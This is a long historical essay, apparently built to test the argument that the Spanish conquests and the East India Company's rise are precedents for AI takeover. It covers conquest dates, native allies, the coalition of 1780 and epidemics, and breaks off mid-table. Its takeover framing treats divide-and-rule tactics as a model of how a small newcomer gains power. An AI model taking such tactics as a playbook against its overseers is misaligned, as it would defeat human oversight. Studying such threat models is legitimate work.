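The historian Matthew Restall argues in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the city's surrender on 13 August 1521 began the Spanish conquest of Mexico rather than ending it. About 1,000 Spaniards were present, and they were very far from controlling the country. Texcoco and Tlaxcala were best placed to dominate the region. Campaigns went on in and around the old empire for another 26 years, and Nahuas and other native soldiers still outnumbered the Spaniards they fought beside. Restall would replace the usual date for the conquest with 1517–1547.

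Far Outliers' *Spanish Conquest Never Complete* (2012) reproduces a passage from one of Restall's books arguing that the conquest remained incomplete. The Araucanians of Chile resisted into the nineteenth century. In 1847 the Maya of Yucatan pushed the colonial frontier back to where it had been in the sixteenth century, and some Maya states lasted into the twentieth. Even where Spain ruled, it seldom governed villages directly. Most settlers were artisans and professionals who depended on native farmers for food, so they let communities run themselves and took labour and produce from them. For centuries most native people under Spanish rule kept their own languages, fields and judges.

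Much of this is compatible with premise 1. The Aztecs had also left local kings in place and taken tribute, and they are still considered to have conquered their subjects. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's talk, one participant said that in some places the Spaniards had simply replaced one empire with another, and that within a generation Spain was taking enough money out of America to cause inflation in Europe. A government that can do that has a great deal of control, even if it doesn't judge disputes in the villages.

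Restall's account of 1521 is a bigger problem for the precedent argument, because it suggests that the Spaniards were still at the mercy of their allies after Tenochtitlan fell. Kokotajlo's test for conquest is whether the local people still had a realistic chance of expelling the newcomers. By that test, 1521 may be too early a date for the conquest.

### Mexico: 1521 or 1541

The case for 1521 is that the Spaniards and their allies had just destroyed the one state trying to drive the Spaniards out. But nearly all the besiegers were Mexican, and most of them went home afterwards. Texcoco and Tlaxcala could probably have killed the remaining Spaniards if they had agreed to. Kokotajlo allowed that the Spaniards may have stayed because too few people wanted them gone, rather than because they had firm control. This is a weakness in his test, since nobody can tell whether a people is unable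 or merely unwilling to expel a newcomer until someone tries.

People in western Mexico rebelled against Spanish rule in 1540, in the region the Spaniards called New Galicia (now Jalisco and Nayarit). Nuño de Guzmán had conquered it brutally, and his successors had not won its people over. Altman's *The war for Mexico's west* describes loosely organised societies with many languages, where the usual Spanish methods had little success. No single ruler could make peace for everyone. When the Spaniard Miguel de Ibarra went to negotiate at the town of Nochistlán, its chief, Tenamaztle, was inclined to accept, but another leader and many of the townspeople refused. Puig Carrasco (2022) describes the meeting in *Nueva Galicia en llamas*, and warns that nearly all the sources for the war come from the Spaniards or their allies.

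The revolt is known as the Mixtón War, after one of the rebels' hilltop strongholds. According to Haskett's *Mixtón War*, religious leaders had promised the rebels victory with divine help, and the rebels came close to driving the Spaniards out of the region. They cut off the regional capital, Compostela, and beat back the first attacks on their hills. Pedro de Alvarado, who had been Cortés's deputy, died in one of those attacks when his horse fell on him. By late 1541 Guadalajara was in danger.

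The viceroy, Antonio de Mendoza, then arrived from Mexico City with an almost entirely native army. One historian cited by Puig Carrasco counts 50,000 Nahuas, an unknown number of Tarascans from Michoacán and 500 Spaniards. Another puts the whole native force at 50,000. On either count there were about a hundred native soldiers for each Spaniard, much as there had been at Tenochtitlan. This time the Mexica marched with the Spaniards, as did the Tlaxcalans. Mendoza arranged the columns so that old enemies did not fight next to each other. He also let the allied lords ride horses, carry Spanish weapons and enslave prisoners.

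Gerónimo López, a settler in Mexico City, complained to the emperor about the allies' weapons. He feared that the rebels would take them from dead allies, or that the allies would themselves revolt. His letter is good evidence for a late date for when the allies could no longer turn back, since twenty years after the siege a Spaniard living among them still thought they might revolt. But the allies' behaviour points to an earlier date. They fought for Mendoza and won, even though they outnumbered the Spaniards, now had some of the equipment, and could see that the Spaniards were in serious trouble.

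The rebels might have driven the Spaniards out of the west, but only the peoples of central Mexico could have expelled them from Mexico City. They lost that chance between 1521 and the end of 1541, and the evidence does not narrow the date much further. Haskett adds that the victory opened the way to the silver mines of Zacatecas, discovered in 1546, which gave Spain a much stronger reason to defend the colony.

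### Peru: 1537 or 1572

Manco Inca came closest to expelling the Spaniards from Peru when he besieged Cuzco in 1536. After the siege failed, he retreated to Vilcabamba, a region of mountains and forest beyond the Urubamba River, where he and his sons kept an Inca state alive until 1572. According to *Vilcabamba and the Fall of the Inca Empire*, he destroyed the bridge behind him, but his pursuers rebuilt it within days and plundered the town of Vitcos. Native allies and Manco's half-brother, Paullu, helped them.

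Manco could still do damage, though on a smaller scale than in 1536, when he had besieged the Inca capital, Cuzco. In 1538 his men surrounded and defeated an exhausted Spanish party at Oncoy, and his raids on the road between Cuzco and Lima forced the Spaniards to found a new town along it. A second expedition spent more than two months in Vilcabamba in 1539 without finding him.

Manco's best remaining hope was that the Spaniards would destroy one another. Followers of Diego de Almagro murdered Francisco Pizarro in 1541, and in 1546 rebels against the king, led by Pizarro's brother Gonzalo, killed the viceroy. Manco was already dead by then. He had given refuge to a few Spaniards from the losing side of an earlier uprising, and in about 1544 they stabbed him to death during a game, hoping to earn a pardon. His heir, Sayri Tupac, was still a boy.

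The Spaniards then spent years bargaining with Manco's sons. Sayri Tupac left Vilcabamba in 1557 for a rich estate near Cuzco. His brother Titu Cusi Yupanqui stayed, but in a 1566 treaty he accepted Spanish rule, a Spanish overseer and Christian missionaries. In return he got an amnesty and a marriage agreement that would bring the same estate to his son. After Titu Cusi died suddenly, his followers killed a missionary they blamed for his death. Within a year the viceroy Francisco de Toledo sent in an army of Spaniards and native allies. The army captured the last Inca ruler, Tupac Amaru, and Toledo had him executed in Cuzco.

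The Incas had probably lost any realistic chance of expelling the Spanish by 1537, less than five years after Atahualpa's capture. Inca independence lasted until 1572, but a ruler who could be bought out with an estate could hardly have retaken Lima. The 1537 date is uncertain mainly because a stronger Inca leader might have taken advantage of the Spanish civil wars.

### India: a chance that reopened

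Indian states had their last good chance of expelling the Company in 1780–82, when Mysore, the Marathas and Hyderabad were all against it. After it finally defeated the Marathas in 1818, no Indian state could match it, though it almost lost northern India in 1857 when its own soldiers rebelled.

In May of that year sepoys at Meerut mutinied, marched to Delhi and proclaimed the Mughal emperor their leader. Most of the Bengal army rebelled or had to be disarmed. Landlords and peasants joined in, especially in Awadh, which was home to many of the sepoys and which the Company had annexed the year before. The British recaptured Delhi in September and Lucknow, the capital of Awadh, the following March. They brought in troops from overseas, but they also relied on Indians. The Madras and Bombay armies mostly stayed loyal, new recruits came from the Punjab, which the Company had finished conquering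 only in 1849, and the rulers of Hyderabad and Nepal took the British side.

The rising of 1857 shows that the chance to expel a conqueror can reopen after it has apparently closed, because a conqueror who depends on local soldiers has trained and armed the people best placed to remove him. The rising failed, so it doesn't prove that expulsion was realistic. But the British government seems to have seen the danger of depending on local soldiers. It abolished the Company's rule in 1858, raised the share of British soldiers in the army and kept most of the artillery under their control.

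India became independent in 1947, less than 130 years after the Marathas' final defeat. A "point of no return" therefore means little without a stated time period. Someone deciding in 1818 whether to resist had lost the chance to do so successfully in his lifetime, which is all that Kokotajlo's argument requires.

### Tlaxcala's privileges

Tlaxcala did better out of the conquest than most of its neighbours. Claire Zabel's *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* lists somewhat better jobs under colonial rule, tribute exemptions, the right to bear arms and permission to keep their original names. The Crown also kept Tlaxcala free of encomenderos, Spaniards who held grants of a town's labour and tribute, and Tlaxcala's own council continued to govern it.

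The Tlaxcalans had to keep defending these gains. They had asked the king for rewards just as the Spanish conquistadors did, and according to the Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture*, they were still reminding the Crown of their services centuries later. Meanwhile, epidemics killed much of the population, and officials kept demanding tribute and labour from the survivors. In 1591 the viceroy obtained 400 Tlaxcalan families to settle the northern frontier, but only after promising them noble status and freedom from tribute. By then the Tlaxcalans were the king's subjects and could no longer leave the alliance, though they could still bargain over its terms.

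Other native towns in the sixteenth century resented Tlaxcala because, in their view, it got the credit and the rewards for doing what everyone else had done. They did not regard it as a traitor, since many of them had joined the Spaniards too.

### What the Huanca counted

The Huanca lords around Hatun Xauxa in Peru used khipus, the knotted cords on which Andean officials kept records, to track what they gave the Spaniards. Khipu Field Guide's *Memoria de los indios que yo Don Jerónimo Guacrapaucar di al marquez* transcribes the list that one of these lords had read out from his cords. The list begins with Pizarro's departure from Cajamarca and ends with the defeat of Gonzalo Pizarro in 1548.

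The entries cover maize, potatoes, llamas, firewood, sandals, pots and people. When Pizarro moved from Hatun Xauxa to Lima, Guacrapaucar supplied 2,930 people to carry Spanish baggage and reported that 138 men and 232 women died. He later took 383 men to help defend Lima against Manco's general, and reported losing two. The worst single loss came in a battle with Atahualpa's general Quisquis, who killed 979 people and carried off 1,131 women.

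Some of the numbers recur. Guacrapaucar claimed to have supplied 826 people for each of three expeditions, which may mean that the cords recorded agreed quotas instead of head counts. A second lord of the valley, whose list Khipu Field Guide also transcribes, said his people had taken goods to Pizarro at Cajamarca and been received as friends. The two lists support the idea of an early alliance, but like the chiefs' petitions, they come from men who wanted a reward.

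The list reveals more about what happened to the Huanca after they took sides. Guacrapaucar described seven attacks by Manco and his captains after the siege of Lima. The attackers killed about 350 people and carried off another 285. In three of the seven attacks, he said, they gave the Huanca's help to Pizarro as their reason. After that, the Huanca could not safely abandon the Spaniards, even if the Incas still had some chance of winning, so an ally could pass the point of no return well before the region as a whole did.

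Rival Spaniards punished the Huanca as well. After Francisco Pizarro's murder, Almagro's son looted their houses because they had helped Pizarro. Gonzalo Pizarro's men later plundered the valley, killed a chief and took children and an unknown number of carriers. The Huanca then gave 5,691 more people to the royal army sent against Gonzalo.

Their chiefs sought rewards through the Spanish courts and petitioned the king. Guacrapaucar's son Felipe travelled to Spain and came back with a coat of arms. The valley's lords also sued one another, and by 1570 the lawsuits had become so expensive that Toledo ordered an inquiry into the damage and had the case papers burned. The lords received the rewards, but most of the dead were carriers, soldiers and their families, so whether the alliance was worthwhile depends on whose interests are counted.

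### The Company's friends

The Company's Indian partners had equally mixed fortunes.

| Partner | What it gained | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Mir Jafar, general in Bengal | The throne in 1757 | The Company deposed him after little more than three years, restored him in 1763, and took over Bengal's revenue soon after his death in 1765 |
| The Jagat Seths, bankers | The removal of a nawab they feared | Mir Qasim, the Company's next choice as nawab, had the two heads of the family killed in 1763 |
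| Awadh | The return of most of its land after its defeat at Buxar, and protection | It gave up about half its territory in 1801, and the Company annexed the rest in 1856 |
| Hyderabad | Protection from the Marathas | It handed over the administration of Berar, a rich province, in 1853, but kept its ruler until India annexed it in 1948 |

Awadh had paid for Company troops for decades and had not fought the Company since the 1760s, but the Company annexed it anyway and justified this by accusing its ruler of misgovernment. Loyalty therefore does not explain why Hyderabad survived and Awadh did not. The rising that followed the annexation made such annexations look dangerous, and in 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect the rights of the remaining princes. Hyderabad, whose ruler had helped to defeat the rising, survived as long as it did partly because of this change in policy.

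### Was it a mistake to ally?

Zabel came to this question through Gary Jennings's novel *Aztec*, some further reading and conversations with AI systems, and she invited historians to correct her. She considered what Moctezuma could have done. He might have killed Cortés and his men, but that would have delayed the Spaniards for an unknown time and perhaps provoked a worse reprisal. A longer resistance might have preserved his people's independence for a while, but with catastrophic losses. He could also have allied with the Spaniards quickly, or fought well at first and then asked for peace, in the hope that they would offer better terms.

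She found it striking that the best choice is still unclear, even with centuries of hindsight. In her view, the Aztecs were unlikely to hold off European domination in the long run, mainly because they were vulnerable to disease. But Cortés had come without the king's approval, so a later expedition might have behaved differently.

One reader replied that a quick alliance looked like a robust strategy. He argued that the Spaniards had not come to exterminate anyone, had a legalistic culture, and probably wanted trade and formal recognition of their king. Zabel answered that they wanted gold, and then people to mine and labour for them, much more than trade. The Aztecs also could not easily have learned how legalistic Spain was from Cortés, because he was defying his own superiors.

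The reader's advice does not depend on the Spaniards being benign. Zabel is right that they wanted gold and forced labour, but Tlaxcala still came out of the conquest better placed than its neighbours. Zabel's question of whether one people's gain was another's loss is a more serious difficulty. Exemption from tribute is valuable partly because others still pay. If every state in Mexico had rushed to join Cortés, the Spaniards would have had less reason to reward any of them, and the other towns' complaints suggest that something like this happened.

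She also compared the Māori of New Zealand with Aboriginal Australians. Both suffered terribly under British settlement, but the Māori kept more land and some legal recognition through the Treaty of Waitangi. They had firearms acquired through trade, strong fortifications, and leaders with whom the British could negotiate. The British also settled New Zealand about fifty years after Australia, when a humanitarian movement in Britain had made the treatment of Aboriginal Australians a scandal. Zabel concluded from these cases that a weaker people should adopt the stronger side's technology quickly, coordinate, learn as much as it can about the newcomers, and make clear how much an attacker would lose, without provoking reprisals.

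Most of that advice takes time, and the Tlaxcalans had about two weeks of fighting to decide. They inflicted heavy losses and then made peace, which resembles Zabel's last option, whether or not they planned it that way. The alliance of September 1519 was sensible given what they knew, which was that the Aztecs had been closing in on them for decades and that Cortés might come to terms with Moctezuma. They did not know how many more Spaniards would come.

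The Tlaxcalans' decision to spare the Spaniards in July 1520 was more plausibly a mistake. The Aztecs had beaten the Spaniards and were reportedly offering Tlaxcala terms, so the Tlaxcalans had a real alternative. Killing the survivors would have ended Cortés's expedition. But it would have left Tlaxcala relying on the word of an old enemy, and more ships would have come from Cuba.

The later allies had fewer good alternatives. The Huanca had two armies passing through their valley and could expect punishment from whichever one they refused. Awadh and Hyderabad had both recently lost wars when they accepted the Company's terms. Mir Jafar had more freedom than any of them, because he commanded much of the nawab's army and could have fought the Company at Plassey. He chose the throne instead and held it when he died, but the nawabs after him reigned on a Company pension.

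## Why the local powers did not combine

The Tlaxcalans, the Huanca and the Nizam of Hyderabad had understandable reasons for siding with the newcomers. But a few hundred Spaniards could not have survived against a united Mexico in 1519, and the Company might have lost southern India if its enemies of 1780 had stayed united. According to Premise 3 of the precedent argument, the conquerors were skilled at using local divisions. How much credit they deserve depends partly on how hard it was for the local powers to combine.

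### Three kinds of divided society

A society is divided, in the sense that matters here, if it meets two conditions. It contains at least two groups that can raise their own armies, and at least one of them would rather have the newcomers' help against a local rival than the rival's help against the newcomers. Ordinary political rivalry does not meet this definition, because rivals often stand together against an outsider. (Whether humanity today meets it is a separate question, which premise 4 raises.)

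The Aztec Empire's subject cities resented its rule and wanted lower tribute or none. They kept their own kings and soldiers, so a whole city could change sides at once. The Inca Empire in 1532 was split by a succession war. Atahualpa's and Huascar's supporters were fighting over the throne, and neither side wanted to break up the empire. India after 1707 was divided among rival states. No ruler could order the others to help him, and each had to consider how strong his partners would be after a victory.

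Most places were divided in more than one way. In central Mexico, Tlaxcala was a rival state that had never been subject to the Aztecs, and the royal family of Texcoco was fighting over its throne. In Peru, the Cañari resented Inca rule. The Company gained from succession disputes in Bengal and among the Marathas. Peoples without a central ruler, such as those of western Mexico, posed a different difficulty for conquerors because no one could surrender on behalf of everyone else.

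These divisions also last for different lengths of time. A succession war ends when one side wins, and Atahualpa had nearly won when Pizarro reached him. Subjects stay resentful as long as the empire treats them badly, and neighbouring states can remain rivals for centuries. Pizarro therefore depended more on timing than Cortés or the Company did.

### Loyalties smaller than an empire

The claim that the local powers should have united assumes that they saw themselves as one people with duties to one another. Shortform's *PDF Summary* of Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* reports that Syed Mohammed Reza Ali Khan, a descendant of Mir Jafar, thinks people judge his ancestor by a modern patriotism that few Indians held in the eighteenth century, when there was no "nation of India" to betray. Khan has an interest in defending his ancestor, but he is right about nationality. Mir Jafar did, however, betray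 the nawab he served.

The Spaniards' allies in Peru likewise called other subjects of the Inca Empire "foreign", and Tlaxcala's neighbours did not regard it as a traitor.

Wider loyalties did exist, and rulers appealed to them in emergencies. Cuauhtemoc addressed the Tlaxcalans as kin, and Manco called on all the former subjects of the Incas. These appeals came late, and the rulers' own governments had given many of their listeners reasons to refuse. A shared identity also doesn't guarantee an alliance. The Maratha chiefs recognised the same nominal head, but one of them drove him from his capital in 1802, which led him to turn to the British for help.

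### One neighbour's choice

The following example illustrates the choice facing a small state next to a strong empire. All the numbers are invented.

The neighbour pays the empire tribute that costs it 10. If it revolts and fails, the empire's punishment costs it 30. A newcomer offers to fight beside it, and with that help a revolt has a 0.8 probability of success. After a success, the newcomer may take over and levy 8, or it may not, in which case the neighbour pays nothing. If *q* is the probability of a takeover after a successful revolt, then:

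Expected cost of revolt = 0.8 × 8*q* + 0.2 × 30 = 6.4*q* + 6

| Probability of takeover (*q*) | Expected cost of revolt | Choice, if tribute costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | Join the newcomer |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | Join the newcomer |
| 0.625 | 10.0 | Either |
| 1 | 12.4 | Refuse |

When *q* = 1, the neighbour refuses even though the newcomer would take less than the empire does, because saving 2 is not worth a one-in-five chance of losing 30.

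The decision depends on *q*, which the neighbour cannot observe. It can count the strangers who have arrived, but it does not know how many more will come or what they will want after the victory. Tlaxcala was in this position in 1519. The newcomer knows more and has an incentive to make *q* look small. The size of the levy is also uncertain. If the newcomer would take 20 rather than 8, the threshold for *q* falls from 0.625 to 0.25. A neighbour that put *q* at 0.5 and expected a levy of 8 would join because it expected a cost of 9.2, but with a levy of 20 the expected cost is 14.

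Better information would not always have kept allies away. Suppose so many others have joined that a revolt has a 0.95 probability of success. Even if the neighbour is certain of a takeover, its expected loss from revolt is now 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 30, or 9.1, which is low enough for it to join. The first allies have to be optimistic about the newcomer's intentions, but later ones only need to expect the newcomer to win. This mechanism could produce the snowball in Kokotajlo's model without anyone being deceived.

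Reasonable choices can also add up to a result that none of the allies wanted. Suppose several neighbours each estimate *q* at 0.5 from the newcomer's present strength, and join. Their combined help strengthens the newcomer and raises the true value to 0.9. Each expected a cost of 9.2 but now faces about 11.8, more than the tribute it wanted to escape. They did the arithmetic correctly but left out the effect of one another's decisions. They could have agreed beforehand to expel the newcomer once the empire fell, but any state that broke the agreement would have had the newcomer's help against the rest.

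The empire can try to outbid the newcomer by lowering the neighbour's tribute. At *q* = 0.5, any tribute below 9.2 would keep the neighbour loyal. But the neighbour has to believe that the tribute will stay low once the empire no longer needs its help. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a promise fails because everyone can see that whoever made it will later gain by breaking it. Cuauhtemoc offered his tributaries one year's relief from tribute, and many of them left anyway.

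The example is simplified. It treats the neighbour as a single decision-maker concerned only with its losses, whereas Tlaxcala had competing ruling houses and also wanted to control Cholula and Tepeaca. It also omits epidemics, which no one could have factored in.

### The coalition of 1780

Indian rulers did combine against the Company. By early 1780 the Marathas, Haidar Ali of Mysore and the Nizam of Hyderabad had formed a confederacy and planned to attack the Company's territories around Calcutta, Madras and Bombay. France, which was already fighting Britain over American independence, supported Mysore.

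Kaushik Roy (2025), who is not the Roy cited above for Company revenue, describes the war in the south in *American War of Independence and British Imperialism in South Asia*. Haidar declared war in July 1780, partly because the Company had captured Mahé, a French port through which he received military supplies. After his victory at Pollilur, his light cavalry burned crops and drove off cattle around Madras. The Company's army could hardly move, since it needed more than 40 oxen to pull a single 12-pounder gun over rough ground. Madras stopped receiving its land revenue, normally worth about £1.1 million a year. The coalition had found an effective way to fight the Company, but its members left the war one after another.

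The Company won over the Nizam by giving him the district of Guntur. The Bhonsle raja of Berar, whose troops in Orissa were best placed to threaten Bengal, did very little. The Peshwa's government recovered most of the coastal land it had lost since 1774 and made peace in the Treaty of Salbai in May 1782. The Maratha states came out of the war almost intact, although the Gaekwad, the Maratha ruler in Gujarat, became a British ally. Haidar died that December, and his son Tipu fought on. Mahadji Sindhia, the Maratha chief who had mediated the treaty, then threatened to join the Company in attacking Mysore unless Tipu made peace too.

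The French had their own priorities. Haidar had asked them for 10,000 soldiers, but only about 400 served with him at first. In February 1781 his cavalry cut off the Company's main army at Cuddalore on the coast, while a French squadron kept supply ships away. The French admiral then sailed to Mauritius to refit, and food reached the army by sea from Madras. A French force of 2,200 men, many of them sick, landed in March 1783, three months after Haidar's death. Britain and France made peace later that year, and Tipu settled with the Company in March 1784.

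*The Native States of India*, an older history, explains that such partners distrusted one another because the Nizam, the Peshwa and Haidar Ali each wanted the other two weakened. If the Nizam defeated Haidar and took the south-east, for example, the Peshwa could no longer expect tribute from him. The same reasoning applies to 1780. Haidar's partners wanted the Company to lose, but a complete victory would have left Haidar, an old enemy of both, in control of the country around Madras. The Nizam had been in a similar position in 1767, when he joined Haidar against the Company, and he changed sides the following year.

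Such a coalition is also easy to break up. Each member can gain from an early peace, and those who stay must fight a stronger enemy with fewer allies. The Company could offer peace to one member at a time. It had internal quarrels too, and its officials in Bombay had helped to start the Maratha war, but its government in Bengal could overrule them. In January 1781 that government ordered ten battalions to Madras, whereas no one in the coalition could order a Maratha army to help Haidar.

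Kaushik Roy regards the war as France's last chance to destroy British rule in India. He thinks a larger French force might have allowed Haidar to defeat Madras decisively, which would have encouraged the Marathas to fight harder and perhaps Awadh to rebel. Haidar's success in 1780 makes such a victory believable, but it is doubtful that it would have encouraged the Marathas, who had reason to fear a stronger Mysore. In 1785, within a year of Tipu's peace with the Company, the Marathas were at war with him in alliance with Hyderabad.

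### Were the Company's allies short-sighted?

In 1790 the Marathas and Hyderabad joined the Company in the Third Mysore War and supplied the light cavalry it had lacked ten years earlier. In Kaushik Roy's account, their horsemen protected the Company's supplies and ravaged Tipu's countryside, so the methods that had nearly ruined Madras in 1780 now worked against Mysore. Historians have usually attributed such help to Indian rulers' failure to see the long-term threat from the Company.

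*Myopia or strategic behavior* (Oak and Swamy, 2012) examines the negotiations before this war and concludes that the Indian rulers who joined the Company acted strategically and in their own interest, not shortsightedly. In 1784 the British Parliament had passed Pitt's India Act, which limited the Company's freedom to start wars in India. The paper argues that the Act changed how the Company behaved and made its promises more believable.

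In an earlier version of their argument, *Commitment and Conquest* (2009), Oak and Swamy call the Company's military strength a mixed blessing, because by itself it could have driven Indian states to unite against the Company. They argue that the states did not unite because they found the Company's commitments more credible than one another's. In a more cautious 2010 version, Oak and Swamy accept the Company's strength and Indian rulers' mutual distrust as correct but incomplete explanations. They argue that the Company's credibility, though imperfect, was "essential to its success".

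This explanation holds only if Indian rulers looked some years ahead, knew roughly what Parliament had decided, and expected the decision to last. In terms of the worked example, the Act lowered their estimate of *q*. Its text gave them some grounds for lowering it. It declared schemes of conquest contrary to the wishes and honour of the British nation, and allowed the governor-general to go to war only to defend British territory or an ally from imminent attack. An ally thus had some protection against the Company and some reason to expect its help.

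The allies' judgement of the Company proved reasonably good for the war of 1790 but poor for the fifteen years that followed. In 1795 the Company refused to help the Nizam against the Marathas, and from 1798 Wellesley expanded its power across India in spite of the Act. To do better, the allies would have had to predict who would govern in Calcutta a decade later and how far London would let him go, which even a ruler who thought ahead could get wrong.

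The Act also cannot explain anything before 1784, including the break-up of the coalition. The Nizam and the Peshwa left that war because they had received something they wanted and because they feared their own partner. Similar motives may be nearly enough to explain the alliance of 1790, since both had recently fought Tipu without British help. Oak and Swamy make a good case that the allies were not fools, but it is harder to show that the Company's credibility was essential. The allies might have accepted weaker promises from anyone willing to attack Mysore.

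The nawab of the Karnatak, the region around Madras, understood that the Company might try to control him, but he overestimated his ability to prevent it. Wibulsilp (2019), in *Nawabi Karnatak*, argues that the nawab and the Company each tried to control the other through military cooperation, and that the nawab's schemes went wrong. By 1780 the Company's demands had bankrupted him, and his troops at Tanjore went over to Haidar.

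### Social ties and conquest

In *Networks of Domination* (2014), the political scientist Paul MacDonald proposes a more general explanation of why European powers conquered some distant societies easily but ran into serious trouble in others. He argues that better weapons cannot fully explain the difference, because European armies lost much of their advantage when they had to carry everything overseas and fight on unfamiliar ground. McAllister, Lawrence and colleagues discuss the book with him in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 6* (2015).

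In MacDonald's account, whether local powers combined depended on two sets of relationships that existed before the conquest. The first is between the conqueror and the local elites, built through trade, politics or culture. Through these ties, the conqueror learns which collaborators are reliable, and local people gain some experience of whether the outsiders keep their word. The second is among the local elites, who need trust and shared interests to organise resistance. He expects conquest to be easiest when local leaders have strong ties to the conqueror and weak ones to each other, and hardest when the reverse is true.

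He tested this on British conquests in India (1798–1805), southern Africa (1842–54) and Nigeria (1884–97), and applied it to the American occupation of Iraq after 2003. By 1798 the Company had traded in India for almost two centuries and could choose among many partners in a fragmented country. In Iraq, American forces won the initial war easily, but they had few local contacts and relied on exiles who were out of touch with the country. They had more success after 2006, when they began to fund Sunni tribal leaders in Anbar province.

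The reviewers accept that collaborators and division mattered, but they question whether the ties had to predate the conquest. Adria Lawrence points out that in southern Africa and Nigeria the British made some alliances during the conquest. She adds that outsiders can create division as well as exploit it. In Morocco in 1904, before the French conquest, a bandit named Raisuni took European hostages and demanded control of Tangier. France pressed the sultan to agree, which strengthened the sultan's rivals. MacDonald replied that most collaborators in his cases had dealt with the conquerors long before anyone planned a conquest.

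Peter Liberman thinks division mattered more than ties to the conqueror, because the British took the fragmented Niger Delta despite having few earlier connections there. He also doubts that lack of contact causes division. When the ruler of Awadh died in 1797, members of the royal family knew one another and still competed for British help in taking the throne. MacDonald answered that ties include material dependence and kinship as well as information. That is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any relationship can count as a tie.

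Michael Neiberg offered two cases against the theory. Britain lost the American Revolution despite having many potential allies, and it won the Opium Wars with few contacts in China. The American case is weaker than it looks. MacDonald noted that General Burgoyne never received the loyalist help he expected in his disastrous 1777 campaign. The historian P. J. Marshall, whom Kaushik Roy summarises, likewise attributes Britain's failure in America to a lack of willing local elites. China is a better counterexample. The Taiping Rebellion, which MacDonald cited as a sign of division there, began only after the first of the two wars had ended.

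Mexico and Peru, which lie outside MacDonald's period, support Liberman's view. Cortés had no ties to anyone in central Mexico when he landed, yet within five months he had an alliance with Tlaxcala. His first allies, the Cempoalans, knew the country's politics and pointed him towards Tlaxcala, so he could use their connections. In Peru, Hernando de Soto tortured envoys from Tarama when they offered him warriors. MacDonald would expect this kind of mistake from a newcomer who cannot tell a friend from a spy, but it did not stop the Spaniards from taking Cuzco.

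Lawrence also raised the possibility that a united society can be easier to conquer, because its leaders can make everyone surrender together. Her example was France in 1940. Peru is a partial example, since Atahualpa's soldiers held back on his orders while he was captive. If the Inca Empire had been a collection of independent states, capturing one ruler would have given Pizarro far less, but recruiting that ruler's neighbours would have been easier.

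## Epidemics: how much did disease decide?

The feuds and rivalries of Mexico and Peru would matter less to the argument that these conquests are precedents for AI takeover if epidemics had ruined the Aztec and Inca states anyway. Kokotajlo has said that his post was criticized mainly for underrating disease.

People who credit disease with the American conquests often treat three claims as one: that it killed most of the population over a century, that it decided the wars, and that it made lasting Spanish rule possible. The first claim has by far the strongest evidence, which people often mistake for evidence about the wars.

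### A century of loss

Nobody took a census of Mexico in 1519, so historians estimate its population from tribute lists and later counts. The estimates below come from a comparison by the historian Robert McCaa, *Table 2. Demographic Disaster in Mexico*. Each percentage is calculated from the two population figures in its row.

| Who made the estimate | Area | Millions in 1519 | Millions in 1595 | Fall |
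|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblat | Mexico | 4.5 | 3.5 | 22% |
| Aguirre Beltrán | Mexico | 4.5 | 2.0 | 56% |
| Zambardino | Mexico | 5–10 | 1.1–1.7 | 66–89% |
| Cook and Borah | Mexico | 18–30 | 1.4 | 92–95% |
| Whitmore | Valley of Mexico | 1.3–2.7 | 0.1–0.4 | 69–96% |

The estimates of Mexico's population in 1519 differ by a factor of more than six, but everyone in the table except Angel Rosenblat estimates that it then fell by more than half. Rosenblat thought a larger fall would have required killing on an unbelievable scale. McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, replies that Rosenblat overlooked disease. McCaa also blames forced migration, enslavement, heavy labour and tribute, and damage to the land. Hungry and overworked people are more likely to die of infections, so no one can divide the deaths neatly between these causes.

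The two epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576 together probably killed more people than the smallpox of 1520. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that smallpox killed 5 to 8 million people and the two later epidemics killed 7 to 17 million in total. These figures assume a large population before the epidemics, whereas Rosenblat estimated that Mexico had fewer than 5 million people. Sixteenth-century writers disagreed about which epidemic was worst. Sahagún, who claimed to have buried 10,000 people in Tlatelolco, thought it was the one in 1545, while Juan Bautista Pomar, the historian of Texcoco, thought it was the one in 1520.

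Nahuas called the later disease *cocoliztli*, or pestilence, and its cause is still uncertain. Acuna-Soto and colleagues think it was a native haemorrhagic fever, which rodents carried and drought made worse. If so, Europeans did not bring the deadliest disease of the century. Ancient DNA points to a European origin instead. *The past, present and future of ancient bacterial DNA* reports that Vågene and colleagues recovered *Salmonella enterica* Paratyphi C, a bacterium that causes a fever similar to typhoid, from teeth in a Mexican cemetery linked to the outbreak of 1545. According to *A 3,000-year-old, basal S. enterica lineage from Bronze Age Xinjiang*, Paratyphi C was already in Norway in the thirteenth century. *Salmonella enterica from a soldier from the 1652 siege of Barcelona (Spain)* reports the lineage known from colonial Mexico in one of the besiegers.

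Bacteria in a few people's teeth show that those people were infected, but not that the same infection killed millions. *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico* (Guzmán-Solís, Villa-Islas and colleagues, 2021) still described the cause of the deadliest epidemics as unknown. A commentary on that paper, *How infectious diseases arrived in the colonial Americas* (Pimenoff and Houldcroft, 2021), added that the transatlantic slave trade may have brought further diseases.

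Smithsonian magazine's *Archaeologists Analyze How Diseases Impacted Indigenous Populations in the Americas* (2026) describes a survey by Alex Garcia-Putnam and colleagues that found no mass or unusual burials identified as the result of colonial-era smallpox. Such graves may not have been found yet, or too few people may have been left to bury the dead. The Spaniards also imposed Christian burial, which could have changed how communities treated bodies. The lack of identified graves casts little doubt on the overall fall in population, which appears in tax records, but it leaves written accounts as the main evidence for when people died and of what.

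### Smallpox and the war for Tenochtitlan

Smallpox arrived in 1520 with Narváez's expedition, a year after Cortés landed. It caused a virgin-soil epidemic, meaning that no one in central Mexico had been exposed to the disease before, so people of nearly all ages could fall ill at once.

| Date | The war | Smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 1519 | Tlaxcala joins Cortés; he enters Tenochtitlan and seizes Moctezuma | None in central Mexico |
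| April to May 1520 | Narváez lands to arrest Cortés | Breaks out at Cempoala |
| 30 June 1520 | The Mexica drive the Spaniards out | Spreading slowly inland |
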